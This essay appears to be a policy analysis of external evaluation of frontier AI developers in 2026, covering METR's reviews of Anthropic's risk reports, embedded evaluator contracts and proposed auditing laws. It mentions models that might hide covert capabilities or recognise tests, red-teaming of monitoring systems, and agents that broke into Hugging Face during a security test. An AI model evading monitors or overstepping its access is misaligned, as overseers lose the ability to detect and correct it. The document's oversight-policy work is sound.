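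New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. For example, a screen outside a meeting room may display the meeting's name, and someone who says that METR does not have access to one model may reveal that it has access to another. Staff should not bet in public prediction markets on matters they may have inside knowledge of.

Another rule is that comments about a developer must use only public information. This protects the companies, but it also stops the people who know most about how they differ from telling anyone. Hooke suspected Oldenburg of passing his secrets to a rival, and Oldenburg handled nearly all the letters himself. Separate teams make such a leak less likely, though at least a few people at METR presumably had to see material from all four companies to write a joint report.

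On 31 August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole an API key, a password that lets software use a developer's models, from a researcher's server that a software fault had exposed to the internet. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and the key worked only for models that were already public. Over three weeks the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. METR also runs such large tests that heavy use did not look unusual.

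In early May, shortly before the joint report came out, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. After a tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services. During the same period, a fault in one of those services could have exposed unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models that METR had put in its database by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

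METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal systems. Several AI companies saw its account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response.

Both incidents were near misses, as METR said, and they show the risk of pooling confidential information from several developers. Someone who wanted such information from all four would normally have to break into four large companies, but could have found some of it by breaking into METR alone. An editor could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material at the company and taking none of it away.

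### Did later agreements improve the terms?

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the joint process in late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October, but does not state its terms. METR did disclose the terms of several pieces of work on Anthropic alone from about the same time, and those terms varied.

Two other agreements gave Anthropic more control than the joint pilot had. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). In October, it had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered part of its August risk report, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues had started that review before Anthropic announced, in *An update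 on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team employee-like access, and they expected different terms in future.

Different terms applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, both published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

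Readers therefore knew more about the gaps than in May, but the gaps were large. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment may be part of the exercise METR lists for August to October, but it covers only one company, so it doesn't show whether several rivals would accept the same terms together.

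Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that developers' claims about the risk of losing control are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Developers find it socially and legally hard to share details with competitors in private, and they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is published. Publishing the evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but not its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

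Her proposal is hardest to follow when the evidence concerns the speed of a company's research, because a competitor could copy whatever made it faster. The November assessment was about research speed, and readers had to rely on METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to interpret it. Other scientists might have helped if they could have seen it.

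## Outside evaluators working inside one developer

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before it published its assessment of the company's research speed. At first its reviewers worked from drafts and other material Anthropic sent them. In October 2026 Anthropic let a METR team start working in its offices, and in November OpenAI announced more limited arrangements with four organisations.

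### METR's reviews, October 2025 to November 2026

The first two of METR's five reviews dealt with sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR still had to assume that the company was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

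METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but should have analysed some of it further. Publishing both was a useful form of registration, because a developer that revises its report during a review could otherwise remove a mistake without readers knowing.

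In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish it. Some of that evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The Royal Society's Committee of Papers could only print a paper or decline it, so it had no way to tell readers that a paper's conclusion was probably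 right but its evidence was inadequate.

By August Anthropic was using a warning threshold based on the speed of progress, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as double the rate before AI began to accelerate the work. Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold, but admitted that it was less confident of this. In November METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier, posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

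### How a reviewer can report on redactions

A reviewer with both the unredacted and public versions of a report can check whether the public version gives readers enough reason to accept each conclusion. The reviewer can also say whether the redactions make the developer's case look stronger or weaker than it is, without revealing what the developer removed.

METR did this in October 2026. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its August report, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that these examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. But people who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and METR warned them without publishing the examples.

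Anthropic could have used its veto to delete that warning, so readers had to trust it not to. The November terms were better in this respect because METR could disclose any redactions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

Reading the full text also can't reveal a bad result that the developer left out of both versions. To find one, the reviewer needs access to the developer's records or the chance to run new tests.

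### What METR concluded in October 2026

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called it "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument in eight parts. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. Another part is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment.

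METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is less reassuring than Anthropic's argument, because METR's main reason might not hold for a more capable model. Anthropic's own list of limitations in its argument included the possibility that its models had stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

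METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An invented example shows why detection matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a well-behaved model passes an alignment test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment only to about 8.6%. If a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, a pass reduces it to about 1.2%. The developer would report the same result in both cases, so readers need to know how often the test would catch a misaligned model. That is hard to measure when models can recognise tests.

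METR had also tested safeguards directly. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Each exercise gave the company specific weaknesses to fix, but neither measured the risk of a catastrophe.

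### Two promises of employee-like access

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught such incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders need the same access as employees so they can examine models the company is still training or using internally, as well as its monitoring and procedures.

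Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 adds that the six could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators.

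OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each organisation a different job:

- Apollo Research would investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training. Its main audience would be OpenAI's own researchers, though it would also publish some findings.
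- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI and METR had also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

### The terms compared

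The three arrangements in the table differ most in how freely the evaluators can look around and what they can publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment team | Models, training data, records and approved staff, within agreed limits | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
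| Redaction | Anthropic may require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Describing the limits | In its November work, METR could disclose redactions and whether they affected its findings | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce may report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

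Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of a contract. Like METR, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluated. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality, and each person needs its approval. This gives OpenAI some control over who evaluates it, as Newton had when he chose the people who judged his dispute with Leibniz. A company with dangerous secrets has good reason to screen its visitors, but if OpenAI rejected a critic on security grounds, readers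 would need to know.

Transluce must let OpenAI see its report before publication, but does not say in its announcement how far in advance. OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", presumably to give the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Like the disclosure periods used for software flaws, these protect the public best if they have a fixed end.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, going directly to the committee if necessary. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so managers can't use a redaction to hide a problem from the people who oversee them.

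The public sees much less. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that serious risks can arise before a model is released. Under this rule, Transluce could find such a risk in an internal model and tell the committee, but its public report would cover only released models.

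Apollo's contract instead bars it from publishing something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an awkward fact. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know whether the employee was right.

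Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. A reader who knows which requests a company refused can at least judge where a reassuring report is weakest.

### The critics and the companies

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

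OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are fair reasons to start with a pilot, but they don't make the access "employee-like". Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators, but argued that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. Apollo had argued for employee-equivalent access only seven weeks before it announced a pilot with narrower terms.

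Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers does a different job from an evaluator that reports to the public.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

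The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor for asking unwelcome questions. The objection about independence looks weaker after METR's later reviews. Within two months of Gyges's article, METR had publicly said that Anthropic's report was far from adequate on misalignment and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Social ties had not kept METR silent, although nobody can tell whether an evaluator without those ties would have been harsher.

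Anthropic relies on evaluators instead of publishing everything for the same two reasons it gave for redacting its April report: misuse and commercial sensitivity. Commercial sensitivity explains much of what readers could not see in November. With employee-like access, METR could probably reach a better-informed judgement, but readers had few ways to check it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will speak candidly. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its programme, OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

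OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

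Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator could still share something he was not allowed to. Outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings to judge whether the punishment was fair. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because they may not know exactly what they are allowed to say. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

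### The minimum conditions

There were already proposed standards for such arrangements. On 18 September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, and staff of METR and Transluce. The letter has five main conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer should not own them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
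2. Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms. The developer should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
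5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant employees.

Both companies have made progress on the second condition by choosing several evaluators. Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to meeting the fifth. Neither fully meets the third, under which the Forum would allow redactions only for certain critical interests. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also covers "other non-public information", which could include almost anything embarrassing that a company has not already announced.

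The Forum also recommends AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, and cites METR's joint report on four developers as an early use of it. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare contracts without piecing them together from announcements.

### A deadline for hiring auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six have since agreed to each hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls,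 and they aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an evaluator but giving it little access and no right to publish. The deadline may still help, because companies without embedded evaluators will have to choose one, and outsiders can then ask about the terms.

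### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

A company can give evaluators access, publish their report and still change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 179 were adverse and met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To qualify, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

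Companies may have fixed some of the problems behind that 86% of warnings without announcing it, or without crediting the evaluator. A company may also keep a fix quiet because describing it would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, so they can't tell how much good the evaluations did. The researchers found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings they could track, and only one case involved binding action.

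The study covers reports published before the new embedded arrangements began, so it can't show whether companies respond better to evaluators in their own offices. Embedded evaluators could discover silent repairs, since they can ask the engineers and test the model again. Transluce's published terms ensure that a board committee will receive its findings, but do not require OpenAI to respond.

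## Proposals for a standing body to check AI developers

Embedded evaluators work at a company's invitation and can't make it act on what they find. In 2026, researchers, company heads and legislators proposed more permanent arrangements, some with legal force.

### The proposals and their legal status

The UK AI Security Institute is already a standing body of this kind. The government pays for it, and companies voluntarily let it test their models.

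Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to judge the evidence for safety claims in the papers it publishes. Authors would list each claim and assign it to a tier:

- **Tier 1** is the default. The authors publish everything that others need to rerun the test.
- **Tier 2** is for evidence that is too dangerous to publish. A confidential panel of five to seven people examines it and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim.
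- **Tier 3** is for evidence that even the panel can't see. The authors may mention the claim as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

This position paper, which is not conference policy, proposes that the conference start with a checklist and try out the panel a year later on at most five papers.

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors and four levels of assurance, from which readers could tell how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 matched best practice when they wrote in January 2026. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

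Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). It would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Thomas (2026) had proposed a similar regulator in April. Under Hassabis's plan, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports, developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. In September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported no consensus on how to proceed.

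Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July, which will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

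A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set up the most detailed system:

1. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, licenses private verification organisations.
2. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hires one of them. The developer gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
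3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will fix. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and explains the redactions.

The third step would stop a company from quietly withdrawing after reading an unfavorable report, which companies could do in METR's joint exercise. The fourth would require the company to respond, which companies often fail to do in public. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

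Six members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July, and it is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse then. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override, so if a later Congress passes the same text, it could displace Illinois's audits before they start.

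| | Who chooses and pays | What it can compel | What it sees | What it reports | Does it endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Nothing | What companies agree to share | Some test results | No |
| NeurIPS panel | The conference chooses; host institutions pay | Changes to a paper, or its rejection | Evidence the authors submit | A public statement of 200–500 words | Only that evidence supports a claim |
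| Auditors proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Accredited private firms; payment still open | Depends on contract or law | More at each level | Full report to the board, shorter one to the public | Yes, with a stated level of assurance |
| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board; mostly industry money | Nothing at first, later a test before US release | Models before release | Whether a model passes | In effect, once a pass is compulsory |
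| Illinois auditors | The developer chooses and pays | Access, backed by state fines | Unredacted material needed for the audit | Whether the developer substantially complied | Compliance only |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer chooses and pays, from a licensed list | Access and a written response, backed by federal fines | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Full report to government, redacted one to the public | Yes, on whether safeguards are adequate |

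### Compliance or safety?

WSGR Data Advisor describes the Illinois audit as a check on whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risks. An auditor can do this with ordinary evidence, such as records of whether the company ran the tests it promised. But a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

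A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That decision is an endorsement, which the Royal Society refused to give the papers in its journal. It also goes well beyond a technical finding, because two verifiers could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree on how many medical discoveries would justify that risk.

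The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access or methods, so it could admit uncertainty. But it would still have to give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. Even METR could offer only a best guess when it reviewed Anthropic's claim about misalignment. The bill should let a verifier answer "we cannot tell" and specify what the developer must do in that case.

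### Three invented claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate their tiers with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The model's developers have trained it to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they make three claims in the paper.

They first claim that, on 2,400 test prompts, the model does not exceed a danger threshold called "medium uplift". This is a tier 2 claim, because the prompts could themselves help someone build a weapon. The panel receives the prompts, the score for each answer, the scoring instructions, the reasons for the threshold and access to the model. The public gets a summary and the panel's statement.

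In the example, the panel finds the claim adequately supported but adds three caveats. The testers did not give the model the extra software it would need to work as an agent, and they did not check whether it recognised the test. The AI model that scored the answers also disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200. At that rate, it would have scored about 190 of the 2,400 answers differently from the humans, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 120 to 300. Scoring errors on this scale might not matter if Frontier-7B was far below the threshold, but they could reverse the conclusion if the result was close. The panel should therefore publish the margin, or at least whether the conclusion would still hold with that much error. It should also query the statement in the authors' description of the test that nobody had estimated the scoring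 error.

The second claim uses public prompts, so it belongs in tier 1 and the authors publish everything. The claim is that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The authors presumably meant "increases", since the model is supposed to refuse these requests. But if the numbers are the wrong way round, training made the model less safe. An editor should catch this and ask which is right. If the editor missed it, any reader could find the error by rerunning the test, but only the panel could catch a similar one in tier 2.

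The third claim is that 90 days of monitoring the model in use "suggests no incident escalation". The authors can't share the evidence even with the panel, so they must weaken the claim and present it only as context. This is sensible even if the monitoring was perfect, because if serious incidents happened once every 60 days on average, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in 90 days.

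The tiers don't address another problem with the invented paper. Its title says that refusal training reduces the model's help with weapons to below the threshold. But the authors relaxed the model's refusals for the first test, so a low score suggests that the model lacked dangerous knowledge, not that the training worked. The second test measured how often the model refused, not how much its answers would help. An editor has to check whether the claims together support the title, as well as who may see the evidence for each claim.

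The proposal's main weakness is that the conference has no authority over claims published outside NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of publishing at the conference, which is true of much of their research. But a developer that disliked the panel's terms could put the same claim in a system card instead.

### Capture by industry

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes complaints that FINRA is too lenient on the firms that fund it. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm that advises on investors' lawsuits counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Fines in Illinois may also be too low to make companies comply. The maximum for a first violation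 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must have an audit. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day.

The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the leading American AI developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has a commercial reason to object, but the large companies also have a commercial reason to prefer tests that small ones can't afford.

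Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for staff and new ways of paying auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues would create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning.

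Industry funding is a smaller problem than letting developers choose their own evaluators. If every developer paid a fixed fee and someone else assigned the evaluator, the evaluator would have little reason to please the developer. The Oxford proposal comes closest to this, because the conference committee would choose which institution hosts each confidential review. Its funding rule is looser, since an evaluator's staff could join the panel as long as no single developer supplied most of its money, so three developers could each supply a third.

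A dangerous model is less likely to be approved if a regulator assigns the verifiers than if the developer chooses them. Suppose each verifier would wrongly approve a certain dangerous model 30% of the time. A developer that could try three verifiers and keep the best answer would get an approval about 66% of the time. If a regulator assigned two and both had to approve, the model would be approved 9% of the time. In practice the difference would be smaller, because verifiers use similar methods and make some of the same mistakes. The FRONTIER Act makes it hard to discard an unfavorable report, since the government receives it too, but a developer could still hire the verifier with the most lenient reputation.

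### Leaks, staff and speed

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. METR's two security incidents show that fear of leaks is reasonable. Both the Oxford proposal and the FRONTIER Act try to limit what leaves a secure room. The Oxford proposal would bar reviewers from keeping copies and have the host log their access. The FRONTIER Act would let developers make auditors work on site and restrict their notes during the annual compliance audit that the bill also requires. These rules make theft harder but also make it harder to check the reviewers' work later. The bill partly solves this by requiring both the developer and the verifier to keep the full assessment and supporting material for at least five years.

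Finding enough reviewers may be harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified and that many have ties to the developers. Their conflict rules would worsen the shortage by excluding anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years. They also estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, or about eight hours for each member. Even if the panel spent all 60 hours reading the 2,400 prompts in their example, it would have 90 seconds for each. It could check a sample and the scoring method but could not repeat the study. In June, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the field had about a year and a half to build the expertise for Illinois's audits.

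Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to improve licensed verifiers' methods and wants verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes". Competition should attract more people to the work. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier and a careful one could have identical records for years. Regulators would have to test the verifiers directly, for instance by giving them models with hidden faults that the regulators already know about.

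Checks also have to keep up with the models. Axios reports that Hassabis's plan would have developers submit a model at most 30 days before release, while Kahn reports at least 30 days. Under Axios's version, a company could comply by submitting a model the day before release. Findings also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that each one should state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when they change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. However, the system could be slow to start, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers could then wait up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier.

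### The view from Beijing

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Hassabis want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from every country. He sees an American effort as a starting point for shared international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that it is unclear why China would follow those standards.

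China's president, Xi Jinping, argued at a conference in Shanghai in July that countries should develop AI together, without any one of them dominating it. Kahn, who reports the speech, does not present it as a reply to Hassabis, but a body run from Washington is an obvious example of what Xi opposed. Chinese developers would also have a practical reason to distrust such a body. Bloomberg reported, according to Kahn, that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a plan for one. The same month, Bessent said the United States would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American AI technology. A Chinese company could reasonably hesitate to send its unreleased model to a body that he helped design and its American rivals pay for.

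American companies would be just as reluctant to submit their models to a Chinese body. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi's call for openness also benefits Chinese companies that give their models away.

The best reply to the Chinese objection is that companies often accept foreign rules to reach foreign customers. Kahn points out that many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement of whether a medicine is safe. But access to customers gives an American body no influence over a model that a government builds for its own army, and little over models that anyone can download. The body could test downloadable models without their makers' help, but by then people would have copies that nobody could recall.

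National bodies could instead run a shared set of tests on their own countries' models and exchange the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that drug regulators already recognise one another's findings under formal agreements. Each country would still have to trust that the other had run the tests honestly, so inspectors from both would need to watch at least some of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union and India as hosts, but none in China.

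### One editor or several?

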